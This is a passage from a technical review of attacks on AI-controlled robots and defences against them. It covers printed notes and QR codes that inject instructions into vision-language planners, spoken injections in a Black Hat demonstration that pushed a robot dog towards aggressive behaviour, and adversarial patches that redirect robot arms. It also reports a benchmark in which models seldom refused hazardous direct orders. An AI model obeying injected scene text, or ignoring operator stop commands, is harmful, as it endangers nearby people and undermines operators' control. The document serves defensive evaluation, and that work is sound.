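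False labels failed here although they worked in Burbano and colleagues' drone tasks, probably because the sorting commands already specified where the item should go. The drones had to decide which roof was safe or which car belonged to the police, and a label appeared to provide that information. Deployers should therefore worry more about labels when the robot's instruction leaves it to decide something important from the scene.

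### Noticing a note and obeying it

Samarakoon and colleagues split each model's success rate into how often its explanation mentioned the note and, in those cases, how often the model followed the note.

GPT-4o: 35.1% × 76.7% ≈ 27%

Gemini 2.5 Flash: 52.1% × 56.4% ≈ 29%

Qwen3-VL-32B: 24.2% × 20.7% ≈ 5%

On this account, GPT-4o detected fewer notes than Gemini but followed a larger share of those it detected. If it had detected as many as Gemini and still followed the same share, the attacks would have succeeded about 40% of the time. A model that reads better could therefore be easier to attack, unless its developer also trains it to disregard what it reads. Burbano and colleagues similarly suggest that their signs transferred to new pictures better on GPT-4o than on InternVL because GPT-4o recognises text better.

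Noticing a note and obeying it are harder to separate than the figures suggest, because the team measured noticing by searching for keywords in a brief explanation that the models had to write after naming the item and the basket. A model that has just put a banana in the wrong basket more or less has to mention the note to explain itself, whereas a model that read the note and disregarded it can leave it out. The method therefore probably understates how often the models noticed a note and overstates how often they obeyed one they had noticed. For the same reason, the finding that 99.9% of successful attacks came with a mention of the note is about what one would expect.

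### Three defences, and robots that have to read

The same team tested three simple defences against all 20 notes. The figures are the attack success rates that remained:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Masking all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

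Adding an instruction to ignore written commands takes almost no effort, and it was almost enough to protect Gemini. But when the operator's command included the full sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time.

For the second check, the same model received the photograph, the command and the proposed plan in a fresh session, and corrected the plan if it didn't match the command. The photograph still contained the note, so the note could mislead the checker too. With the check, GPT-4o's rate fell to about 15% of its original level. The check also adds another call to the model. A planner that makes one plan per parcel probably has time for that, but a VLA that outputs several actions a second doesn't.

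Masking uses a text-recognition program to find writing in the picture and paint over it before the picture reaches the model. None of the 5,400 attacks got past masking, but every note was printed and lay in the same place, and the team didn't redesign any note to evade it. Writing that the program misses, perhaps because it is handwritten or at a steep angle, would still reach the model.

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, which requires no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences may make them worse at tasks where the robot has to read shelf labels, food packaging or medicine labels, but they didn't measure this. *RoboJailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on robots' models, offers a way to do so by pairing every harmful goal with a harmless one, so that a defence that blocks too much scores lower.

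Masking text should do little harm at the parcel depot, because the arm's model is given the bin number and doesn't need to read anything. The integrator would still have to check that the arm can pick up parcels with painted-over rectangles, which may be unlike anything in its training data. In a pharmacy, masking would remove the name of the drug. A separate program could read the labels and pass on only names in the pharmacy's stock list, with all other text masked. That would block sentences but not a forged label bearing a real drug's name, and neither team tested this approach.

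Robots in public have a harder problem, because some of the signs that strangers show them are legitimate. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car has to respond to a worker holding a sign at roadworks, and that authentication works only where the robot knows in advance whose commands to accept. They conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and its task. That is surely the right aim, but it is a problem for the models' developers, and a deployer can't solve it with a setting. This judgement is difficult with safety notices, for example, because notes framed that way were among the hardest for the second check to catch on Gemini, and a robot that ignored every safety notice would also be dangerous.

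### Speech, and the robot dog at Black Hat

A robot that listens for spoken commands has the same weakness, and an attacker can exploit it without entering the camera's view or leaving anything behind.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, on a Russian security news site, that a team called BT6 demonstrated attacks through both speech and images at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The target was a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot running on two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, and the team used only the robot's standard camera and microphone. In one demonstration, phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's context and could shift the robot towards more aggressive behaviour. In another, the team showed the camera a QR code containing an instruction to run up to a person and jump.

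Antipov writes that the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the QR code. He doesn't report the number of trials or the success rate, and he describes no contact with a person, despite a headline about an attack. The demonstration is good evidence that such an attack is possible on a robot that people can buy, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. The masking defence may also miss the QR code, because it relies on a program that looks for letters.

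BT6 grouped the failures by how they affect the operator's control. The robot may make a movement that conflicts with its task or safety rules, it may start taking orders from the attacker's material instead of from the operator, or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret what the operator says next. The last is the most worrying for a deployer who plans to tell the robot to stop in an emergency, because a stop command that passes through the model is not a safety function.

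The harm also depends on which functions the model can switch on. The team reported that the Go2's firmware contained a skill whose name referred to attacking people and a separate command that turned off obstacle avoidance. The integrator should remove skills the site doesn't need so that an injected instruction can't call them.

A prompt injection can also lead to an ordinary computer break-in. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the 39C3 hacker congress, Qu, Xu and Xiao described using one on the AI agent in Unitree's robots to run their own code with full control of the robot's computer.

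### What is known about newer models

GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL all came out in 2024 or 2025, so the success rates above may be too high or too low for a robot installed now. The Black Hat team used a current model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2. Google DeepMind (2026) published its documentation on 30 July, days before the conference.

Google has since reported 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks for Gemini 4 Argon and released its robotics benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). This doesn't mean that the model resists 99.5% of attacks that use signs. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey, distinguishes jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules, from prompt injections, which override or conflict with its original instructions, but notes that the two often overlap.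 Obeying a note that sends a parcel to bin 3 breaks no rule about harm, so a model could score perfectly on jailbreaks and still follow the note.

A deployer also cannot rely on the model to refuse a dangerous injected order. In RoboHarm, a September 2026 benchmark, researchers directly ordered real two-armed robots to carry out five hazardous tasks, using GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*).

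Nearly all of this evidence concerns planners. Neither Burbano and colleagues nor Samarakoon and colleagues tested a VLA like the one at the depot. Training on robot movements may have weakened such a model's ability to follow written sentences, or the model may have kept enough of that ability to be misled. An integrator can easily check by putting a few harmless written instructions in view and watching whether the arm's movements change.

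## Estimating real-world risk from laboratory results

A published success rate is measured on one model, with one set of camera positions and one collection of scenes. At the depot, the model has had extra training, the camera hangs over a moving belt, and the light changes whenever someone opens a loading door. Before using a published rate to judge the sticker on the belt frame, the deployer has to consider how these differences would change the rate and how much of it could be due to chance.

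### Why attacks usually weaken outside the laboratory

Printing is the first step at which a physical attack can lose strength. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* reports that when a chart of 216 colours was printed and scanned, the colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. Limiting the ink did not always weaken the attack. But when the researchers also required coarse detail, smooth areas and a resemblance to an ordinary cargo marking, one decal's simulated success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

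Lighting also changes the colours, but in the same simulations it affected the attack less than the camera's position did. A decal on a vehicle's roof made one model miss the vehicle in 17.4% of morning pictures and 10.8% of evening ones. The miss rate was 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead and zero when it was more than 60 degrees from overhead. Among the near-overhead pictures, the miss rate fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.

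Bagley and colleagues used a real camera to test how distance and angle change the effect of patches. They displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of people, then measured a detector's confidence that a person was present. The camera stood 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side. For comparison, they repeated the test with a blank screen and with random noise. The patches generally had less effect from further away, but the effect jumped at some distances, and some patches still worked at extreme angles. A deployer therefore can't assume that a patch that fails at 3 metres will also fail at 5.

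A patch pasted onto simulated pictures stays in view throughout, but at the depot the arm or a tall parcel will also sometimes hide a sticker on the belt frame, and the wrist camera may never record it.

Attacks often weaken further when used on a model other than the one they were designed for. Bagley and colleagues computed their patches on one detector. In digital tests, one patch also cut a second detector's accuracy score from 100 to 27. The team also tested physical patches on other detectors, but wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported". If other laboratories also leave out weak results, published attack success rates will be too high on average.

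A new scene can have a similar effect. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, the strongest patch in one simulated environment redirected the robot in 72.8% of runs on the table layouts used to compute it, but in 53.6% on new layouts. The contrast is sharper in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, where the OpenVLA variant whose success rate fell to 5.75% against patches computed from the simulator's own pictures had a success rate of 40.25% against patches computed from recordings of real robots. The two sets of patches were also computed with different surrogate models, so the unfamiliar pictures may not explain the whole difference.

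The robot's own movement adds motion blur, while path smoothing and the closed loop can undo some of the errors. The closed loop can also make an attack designed on recorded pictures fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks* gives an example from one simulated scene. Three attacks matched the attacker's chosen actions on recorded pictures more closely than a fourth did, but only the fourth succeeded when the robot ran. Under the other three, the robot drifted further from the recorded path, and the actions they were designed to cause no longer suited its position. One scene proves little, but it is a good reason to distrust any success rate that researchers measured without letting the robot move.

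These causes overlap, so estimating a separate reduction for each and multiplying them together can overstate their combined effect. For example, printing and distance both remove fine detail, so a patch that lost its detail in printing has less to lose at 5 metres.

### An outdoor test that reversed the ranking

The gap between laboratory and real-world results can change which attack works best. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed patches to hide cars from a detector for aerial images. One kind covered part of the car's roof, and the other was a set of strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests on a street scene, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 81% and the roof patch cut it by 71%. Random patterns in the same places cut it by 22% and 29% respectively.

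The team then printed the patches and filmed real cars on the street. With the cars parked in the sun, the roof patch cut the detector's confidence by 75% for a grey car and about 72% for a white one. The strips cut it by only 57% and 25%.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found the same ranking in digital tests, with a cut of 86% for the strips and 73% for the roof patch. They suggest that the strips have to line up with the car, so small placement errors, partial occlusion and changes of viewpoint weaken them, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it separately. Woo and Lee's outdoor results are the 2021 figures, which they credit to Du and colleagues, so the two papers contain only one outdoor experiment between them.

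In that experiment, the team tried the strips outdoors on only two parked cars and filmed no random patterns there, so part of each fall may come from the paper rather than the pattern. The digital ranking also depends on the measure. By a standard accuracy score, which a stronger attack pushes lower, Woo and Lee's roof patch already did slightly better in the digital tests, at 6.0 compared with 7.5 for the strips.

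Changing the site affected the results as much as changing the patch. On the street, with the camera about 40 metres up, a roof patch cut the detector's confidence in the white car by about 72%. In a car park, with the camera about 60 metres up, the reduction was only 25%, even though Du and colleagues had computed patches for both sites.

At the depot, a patterned parcel resembles the roof patch because the pattern travels with the object, while the sticker on the belt frame is more like the strips. The parcel's pattern may therefore lose less of its effect outside the simulator than the sticker does. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to dismiss the parcel sender as a threat just because a simulation ranked another attack higher.

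### What a small experiment can establish

A robot that fails 90% of the time will fail nine times in a row in about 39% of nine-run experiments, so nine failures out of nine don't establish a failure rate of 100%. To find the lowest rate that is still plausible, one can look for the rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

The nine physical runs in *When Robots Obey the Patch* give a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of about 72% on the failure rate, counting failures from any cause.

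When an attack never succeeds, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For mixed results, the table gives a 95% confidence interval, which has both a lower and an upper bound. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The table's intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

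| Experiment | Result | Observed rate | 95% bound or interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Robots Obey the Patch*, real robot | 9 failures in 9 | 100% | At least 72% |
| Redirection, new method | 8 successes in 15 | 53% | 30% to 75% |
| Redirection, older method | 4 successes in 15 | 27% | 11% to 52% |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), bottle task, no patch | 14 failures in 50 | 28% | 17% to 42% |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), bottle task, patch | 44 failures in 50 | 88% | 76% to 94% |

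The two redirection intervals overlap between 30% and 52%. It is better to compare the methods directly, because overlapping intervals don't prove that they are equally good. If they were equally good, a gap of 8 to 4 or wider, in either direction, would still appear about 26% of the time. The two intervals for the bottle task are far apart, so luck is a very poor explanation for that difference.

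The aerial-decal study shows how a small sample can suggest a gap between simulated and physical results that may not exist. The researchers printed their decal at a reduced scale, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each scene with and without it. They moved the camera closer in proportion, so that each model looked as large as a real vehicle would from the air. In the 21 pairs of photographs whose equivalent height fell within the simulated range, the decal never made the detector miss the vehicle.

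In simulation, the attack succeeded 12.1% of the time from nearly overhead. All 21 physical attempts from there failed, but the upper bound on the physical success rate is still 13.3%, so the true rate could equal the simulated one. With a true rate of 12.1%, 21 attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The study therefore does not claim a gap between the two rates, and estimates that detecting one would take on the order of 100 pairs. The only physical success came at closer range, outside the simulated heights.

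Even the 13.3% bound may be too low, because it treats the 21 pairs as independent although they came from only seven camera positions. If pairs from the same position always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be seven and the upper bound would rise to 35%.

Confidence intervals account only for chance variation within the experiment. The interval for the bottle task applies to that arm, patch and room, and more runs with the same setup would narrow it without making it any more accurate for the depot.

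### Why a low rate can still matter

Suppose the sticker spoils only 1% of picks, and the arm makes 500 picks an hour. If the picks are independent, the chance that the sticker spoils at least one of them within the hour is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

An attacker is almost certain to cause at least one failure, but the chance of spoiling one particular parcel is still 1%.

Real picks are not fully independent. The sticker might work only in low evening sun, during one hour in 20, and spoil 20% of picks in that hour. The average is still 1%, but the arm spoils about 100 parcels in that hour and none in the other 19, so a short test at noon would miss the problem.

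Attackers can also try again. If each altered parcel has an independent 5% chance of going astray, a sender who posts 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one success. If every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a poor match with the depot's model, posting more copies won't help, but a new pattern might. In one of the redirection study's simulated environments, making each patch took about six hours on one graphics processor.

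That team also updated the patch as the robot's path changed, which recovered some of the effectiveness lost in closed-loop operation. On one simulated model, this raised the patch's success rate from 50.4% to 69.6%. An attacker with a copy of the robot and its model can do the same, so a low success rate for a patch computed from fixed recordings is not an upper limit on what such an attacker could achieve.

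The attacker may also be able to choose the location. The aerial decal's success rate against one model averaged 12.7% over all viewpoints, but was 69.1% from low, nearly overhead viewpoints. A cleaner who can see the depot's camera can pick a favourable spot, so the highest published success rate may predict that attacker's success better than the average. An average across models can also hide a vulnerable one, as it did in the tests on commercial cars.

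A fixed camera helps the attacker in another way. The decal, which had to work on many vehicles from many viewpoints, succeeded on 41.7% of 24 near-overhead pictures. When the researchers instead computed a separate patch for each picture, within the same limits on colour and detail, all 24 attacks succeeded. They tested each patch on the picture used to compute it and left out the effects of printing, so 100% is an upper limit, not a forecast. But the depot's overhead camera stays fixed above the same belt all year, so the attacker's task there is closer to designing a patch for one picture than a decal for many vehicles and viewpoints.

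### The depot in numbers

The deployer can now make a rough estimate for the belt-frame sticker:

expected loss per shift = P × N × (F − R) × g × C

*P* is the chance that a computed patch is in view during a given shift, and *N* is the number of picks in that shift. *F* and *R* are the task failure rates with the computed patch and with a random one. The site factor *g* is the share of the difference *F* − *R* that remains at the depot after the losses described above. *C* is the average cost of a failed pick.

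*F* and *R* should come from the same experiment. Liu and colleagues' simulation is a reasonable choice because they tested OpenVLA-OFT, which, like the depot's model, is a fine-tuned version of a public one, and they computed the patch on a different model. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 50.75% of runs with the computed patch and 12.5% with the random one, a difference of about 38 percentage points. Their patch lay under the object, but the sticker is at the edge of the belt, so *g* also has to allow for the sticker's worse position.

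The subtraction leaves out the about nine points that the random sheet added by itself. The deployer should count those points as a reliability problem instead.

The table assumes two equal shifts for the depot's 8,000 parcels a day.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a patch is in view (P) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Guess |
| Picks per shift (N) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Depot's records |
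| Extra failures in simulation (F − R) | 38 points | 38 points | 38 points | Liu and colleagues |
| Share that survives at the site (g) | 1% | 10% | 50% | Guess |
| Cost of a failed pick (C) | $2 | $5 | $20 | Guess, until the depot checks its accounts |
| **Expected loss per shift** | **Under 1 cent** | **About 77 cents** | **About $153** | |

The high estimate is about 50,000 times the low one, and the entire spread comes from the three guesses. A more precise figure for *F* − *R* would hardly narrow it. The depot can find *C* in its accounts and learn something about *g* by testing its own arm, but *P* depends on people's intentions and will remain a guess.

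The average is also misleading, because on nearly every shift there is no sticker and no loss. It is more useful to leave out *P* and estimate the loss once someone has put the sticker up. With the middle values, the arm spoils about 153 extra parcels per shift, costing about $765. If nobody finds the sticker for ten shifts, the loss is about $7,650.

How soon anyone notices depends on how often the arm fails without the attack. If it fails about as often as Amazon's Vulcan did in early 2025, it already spoils around 360 parcels a shift. Another 153 should stand out in the figures. With the low value of *g*, the sticker adds only about 15, which is within the normal variation between shifts, so the weaker attack could go unnoticed for longer.

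The deployer can't estimate the risk of injury the same way, because the arm trials measured only failed tasks. Instead, the deployer has to start from how fast and how forcefully the arm can move, who can get within its reach, and what would stop it.

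## Making the policy harder to mislead

The depot's deployer may be unable to retrain the VLA, but the integrator can retrain it and add software that checks the policy's inputs or outputs. As evidence that such a defence works, a supplier will probably quote the robot's success rate with a patch in view. That rate means little unless the deployer knows whether the testers designed the patch before or after they added the defence. A fixed patch, computed against the undefended model, may fail only because the model has changed. In an adaptive attack, the testers redesign the patch to get past the defence, so the result better indicates what a determined attacker could do.

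The simplest defences hardly work. Wang and colleagues tested their partial-observation attack against a policy whose input pictures were first compressed or blurred. Compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring to 80.2%. The stronger defences below target computed patterns, while signs with readable words need other measures, such as masking text.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

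Xu and colleagues proposed a way to train a VLA against their own encoder-based attack. They retrain only the visual encoder, to minimise:

α × |E(v) − E₀(v)|² + (1 − α) × |E(v + patch) − E₀(v)|²

Here *v* is a clean picture, *E₀* is the original encoder and *E* is the one being trained. The first term keeps the features of clean pictures unchanged. The second pulls the features of a patched picture towards those of the same picture without the patch. The software computes new patches throughout training and restarts from random colours every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern. The rest of the model stays the same, and the robot runs as fast as before.

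On OpenVLA, this training lowered the average failure rate under their attack from 100% to about 66%. It also made the model much less sensitive to clutter. With a patch of random noise in view, the failure rate fell from about 47% to 27%, almost the same as with no patch. The failure rate with no patch rose by less than two percentage points. A deployer could reasonably want this training even if nobody attacks the robot.

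*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same training on the newer OpenVLA-OFT, with patches in the pictures from both cameras. Each success rate in the table comes from 500 simulated runs.

| Policy and patches | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no patch | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Original, patches | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned, no patch | 96.4% | 92.6% |
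| Fine-tuned, fixed patches | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuned, redesigned patches | 85.4% | 43.8% |

A supplier could truthfully quote 85.2% for the longer tasks, but redesigning the patches roughly halved that figure. The redesign required access to the fine-tuned model, which a parcel sender would not have. The integrator therefore has good reason to keep the fine-tuned parameters private, even when the starting model is public.

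Training against one attack may give almost no protection from another. Fine-tuning the original OpenVLA against Xu and colleagues' attack raised its success rate under that attack from zero to 60.4% on the shorter tasks. Under a different attack, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 2.8% of the time.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the model's attention weights, which set how much each square of the picture contributes to an action, and a defence against it. The attack uses a patch that draws these weights to itself and away from the gripper and the object. The defence trains the model so that its attention for each action matches the original model's attention on a clean picture. With patches redesigned against the defended model, OpenVLA failed in 28.6% of runs, compared with 23.5% with no patch. After ordinary adversarial fine-tuning,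 it failed in 96.6% of runs under the same kind of attack.

This is the best adaptive result for any of the retraining methods, but the test favoured the defence. The redesigned patches were still meant to capture the model's attention, which is what the training teaches the model to resist. An attacker who knew about the defence might try a different approach. The same team designed the attack and the defence, and lists adaptive attacks by third parties as future work.

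Adversarial fine-tuning took 50,000 training steps for each group of tasks, which would be a burden at a site where the work often changes. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* describes a way to reuse the training. The researchers fine-tuned encoders on two groups of tasks, recorded how the parameters changed, and added the average change to an encoder for a third group. The two sets of changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so their average was smaller than either. Scaling it up by a factor of 1.35 raised success on the shorter tasks from 76.6% to 95.4% against fixed patches. Against redesigned patches, the transferred defence did about as well as direct training, with 81.2% success on the shorter tasks and 46.6% on the longer ones. The method works only between models whose encoders started out the same. It can also reduce success in normal work more than direct training does.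 With no patch present, π0's success on longer tasks fell from 81.0% to 75.8%.

### Certified masking

Fine-tuning does not guarantee protection against a pattern that nobody has tried. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with a proof, although the proof covers less than the word "certified" may suggest.

The software has a fixed set of square masks, spaced so that any patch up to a certain size lies completely under at least one of them. If the masks are *M* pixels wide and start *s* pixels apart, the widest patch they are sure to cover is:

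P = M − s + 1

Masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart, for example, cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

The policy computes a candidate action from the picture with one mask on it. The software then adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and the policy recomputes the action each time. If all these actions are close enough to the candidate, the robot carries out the candidate. If one isn't, the software tries a candidate from a different first mask. This works without anyone knowing where the patch is, because one of the second masks must have covered it. An accepted candidate is therefore close to at least one action that the patch could not have affected.

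"Closely enough" needs a definition, because two masks may hide the mug or the gripper and change the action even when there is no patch. The integrator therefore records clean runs and measures the usual disagreement *Q* for each pair of masks, set at the 95th percentile. A candidate passes if, for every second mask:

disagreement / Q ≤ τ

The team used a separate batch of clean runs to set the tolerance τ. They chose a setting that allows up to half of clean runs to include a decision that fails the test. A more lenient setting would certify more runs, but each certificate would be based on looser agreement.

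If every decision in a run passes, each action was within the tolerance of one the policy would have computed with the patch hidden. This holds for any pattern, even one designed with full knowledge of the defence. The robot may still fail its task, because the policy can be wrong even when the patch is hidden.

The proof assumes that each camera's picture contains a single patch no larger than the limit. Two stickers at opposite ends of the belt would break this assumption, as would one sticker larger than the limit. If the depot's overhead camera covers one metre of belt with 224 pixels, a 38-pixel limit corresponds to about 17 centimetres. A patterned parcel a few centimetres from the wrist camera could fill the picture. Raising the limit requires larger masks or more of them, and in the team's tests both success and certification fell as the limit rose.

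If no candidate passes, the robot still carries out the one with the lowest disagreement measured so far and marks the decision as uncertified. The proof does not cover these actions, so the deployer should ask how the controller responds to that mark.

The table gives average results in simulation. "Certified" means that the robot completed the task and every decision passed.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Object texture: success | Object texture: certified |
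|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked pictures | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π0.5, a later version of π0 | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

About a quarter of π0's successes under the patch attack had no certificate. On longer tasks with patterned objects, the two OpenVLA models fell below the averages, succeeding only 37% and 40% of the time.

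The main results don't include the delay, but the number of predictions gives a rough idea of it. With 64 masks, one of the settings the team tried, a decision takes at least 66 predictions, and more than 4,000 if every candidate fails at its last check. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 265 milliseconds per OpenVLA decision on a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, 66 predictions in a row would take more than 17 seconds. Faster models and parallel processing would shorten this, but a deployer should ask for the delay on the robot's own computer before considering anything else about the defence.

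### Checking the picture against the joints

Wang, Xu and Li make use of information that a patch can't alter. The joint readings, the shape of the arm and the camera's calibrated position together determine where the gripper and wrist should appear in the picture. Separately, the software scores how much the policy's features for each square resemble those of a robot, using reference features from clean pictures. It then measures how far the robot-like squares lie from the expected place:

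D = √(Σ w × d²)

For each square, *w* is its share of the total resemblance and *d* is its distance from the nearest square where the arm should be. If the arm is located perfectly, *D* is zero. If a patch eight squares away accounts for 10% of the resemblance, *D* rises to about 2.5 squares. When *D* passes a threshold, the software finds the squares outside the arm's expected position that contribute most to *D* and stops the encoder from using them.

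The defence requires no retraining. In simulation, it raised OpenVLA's average success rate under the *VLA-Hijack* patch from 2% to 62%, close to the model's 68% with no patch. It raised π0's success rate under the same patch from 21% to 89%. The detector caught 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0.

The joint check also did better than five older detectors that use only the picture when the attack was an ordinary-looking image of a second robot arm. On OpenVLA, it gave an attacked picture a higher score than a clean one 97% of the time. The best of the five did so 78% of the time, and the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. For computed patches on π0, however, one of the older detectors did as well as the joint check.

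The detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean pictures on OpenVLA. If the depot's arm uses 50 pictures per pick, that rate would produce around 3,400 false alarms in a shift of 4,000 picks. Each one only makes the policy disregard a few squares, and average success with no patch stayed at 68% with the defence on. But nobody could investigate that many alarms, so the deployer should watch for a change in their rate instead. A knocked camera would also raise the rate, since the arm would no longer appear where the calibration places it. The check is therefore also useful for detecting faults, provided staff recalibrate the camera rather than turn off the alarm.

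Wang, Xu and Li also redesigned an attack to keep *D* low. In simulation, it could escape detection only by becoming about as weak as random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model, one group of tasks and variants of one attack. The check can also miss a pattern that affects only how the policy perceives one particular parcel, which an attacker could use to make the arm mishandle that parcel.

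### Finding and removing the patch

*RECLAIM* uses the policy's attention to locate the patch. The software maps where attention stays high over time, discounts the places where the arm should be according to the joint readings, and picks out up to five suspicious regions. It then tries nine edits on each region, such as filling it with grey, blurring it or painting it over from its surroundings. To be chosen, an edit must draw attention away from the region, and a different type of edit must redistribute the remaining attention in a similar way. The software also favours edits that reduce uncertainty in the policy's prediction of its next action.

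In simulation, a defense tested by Zhu, Guo and colleagues raised OpenVLA's success rate from zero to 52.9% under an attack from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024). Two patch removers designed for ordinary vision models did worse on the tasks where they were compared. NORA, another VLA, improved only from 37.1% to 40.1%. The researchers tested only fixed patches and did not test on a real robot.

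The average decision took 549 milliseconds, about twice as long as without the defence. But the software does a full search only once every 20 steps, and each search takes 5.9 seconds. That delay is a problem for any robot working beside a moving belt, because at half a metre per second a parcel would travel almost three metres during one search.

The edits probably also made the policy worse at normal work. On longer tasks with no patch, success fell from 50% to 30%. Luck could explain that drop, since there were only 20 runs on each side, but success also fell by 25 points with a plain grey patch and with a scrambled one, across 60 runs each.

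A patch that comes into view just after a full search can act for almost 20 steps before the next search. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of such a delay by switching OpenVLA-OFT to an adversarially trained version partway through a run, with the patch still in view. On longer tasks, 47.4% of runs finished if the switch came 0.4 seconds after the patch took effect, but only 20.5% did if it came after two seconds. With no switch, 7.7% finished, and training on pictures with altered colours and lighting, which suppliers often call augmentation, did not change that figure. Deployers therefore need to know how quickly a detector acts as well as how accurate it is.

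### More cameras and depth

A second camera helps most when the attacker can reach only one. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, undefended OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 93.2% of longer tasks with no patch, 68.4% with a patch in the external camera's image, 48.2% with one in the wrist camera's image, and 10.0% with patches in both. A wrist camera can also help compensate for changes that aren't attacks. In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), moving the external camera reduced success by 19 points for a policy with a wrist camera and by 67 points for one without.

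But an added camera also gives an attacker another way to stop the robot. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), hiding the wrist camera's view lowered the policies' performance by an average of 56 percentage points. The policies had been trained with two cameras and had come to depend on both.

One object can also mislead both cameras. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) argues that flat patches lose much of their effect on a moving wrist camera, and uses a patterned 3D object instead. Liu and colleagues misled both cameras with a flat sheet by computing its pattern for both views together. Adding more cameras may not solve this. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) reports digital attacks on a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs. Adding views weakened an attack that altered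 each picture separately, but strengthened one that coordinated the changes across pictures. A deployer adding a second camera should therefore try to place it where it cannot see the surface most likely to carry a sticker.

Depth cameras measure distance, which ink on a flat sheet doesn't change. A program that compares depth with the colour picture could in principle detect that a "robot arm" on the bench is only a flat picture. It would miss a pattern on a real parcel, because the parcel has the expected shape. The deployer also needs to check whether any software uses the depth readings. Lu, Peng and colleagues fitted their robot with two depth-capable cameras, but its policy used only the colour pictures.

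### Results on real arms

Four of the studies include trials with printed patches on a real robot arm. The last column of the table gives the share of the success lost under attack that the defence restored.

| Defence | Trials per condition | No patch, undefended | Patch, undefended | Patch, defended | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 100 for each of 4 tasks | 68.0% | 20.3% | 48.5% | 59% |
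| Adversarial fine-tuning, borrowed from other tasks | 100 for each of 4 tasks | 68.0% | 20.3% | 45.8% | 53% |
| Attention-focused fine-tuning | 100 for each of 3 tasks | 72.0% | 23.0% | 65.0% | 86% |
| Certified masking | 10 | 90% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Check against joint readings | 20 | 95% | 25% | 80% | 79% |

The result for certified masking is too small to support any conclusion. Even if the defence had no effect, chance would produce a gap of two or more successes, in either direction, about half the time. Only three of the ten defended runs earned a certificate. The joint check raised successes from 5 in 20 to 16, an improvement much too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

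None of the four studies reports redesigning the printed patch against the defended arm, so their results are best read as results for fixed patches. In the simulations of adversarial fine-tuning on longer tasks, redesigning the patch cut the remaining task success by about half. The physical results also omit how well the defended arm works with no patch in view, and the depot's arm will operate that way nearly all the time.

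For the depot, attention-focused fine-tuning and the joint check look like the best defences to ask for. The fine-tuning adds no delay, and the joint check needs no retraining, only a calibrated camera that can see the arm. An integrator who combines them will have to collect the reference features again after fine-tuning, because it changes the encoder that the joint check depends on. None of these studies tested the two together. Even the defended arms failed in at least a fifth of trials with a patch in view, so the depot still needs protection that works whatever the policy does.

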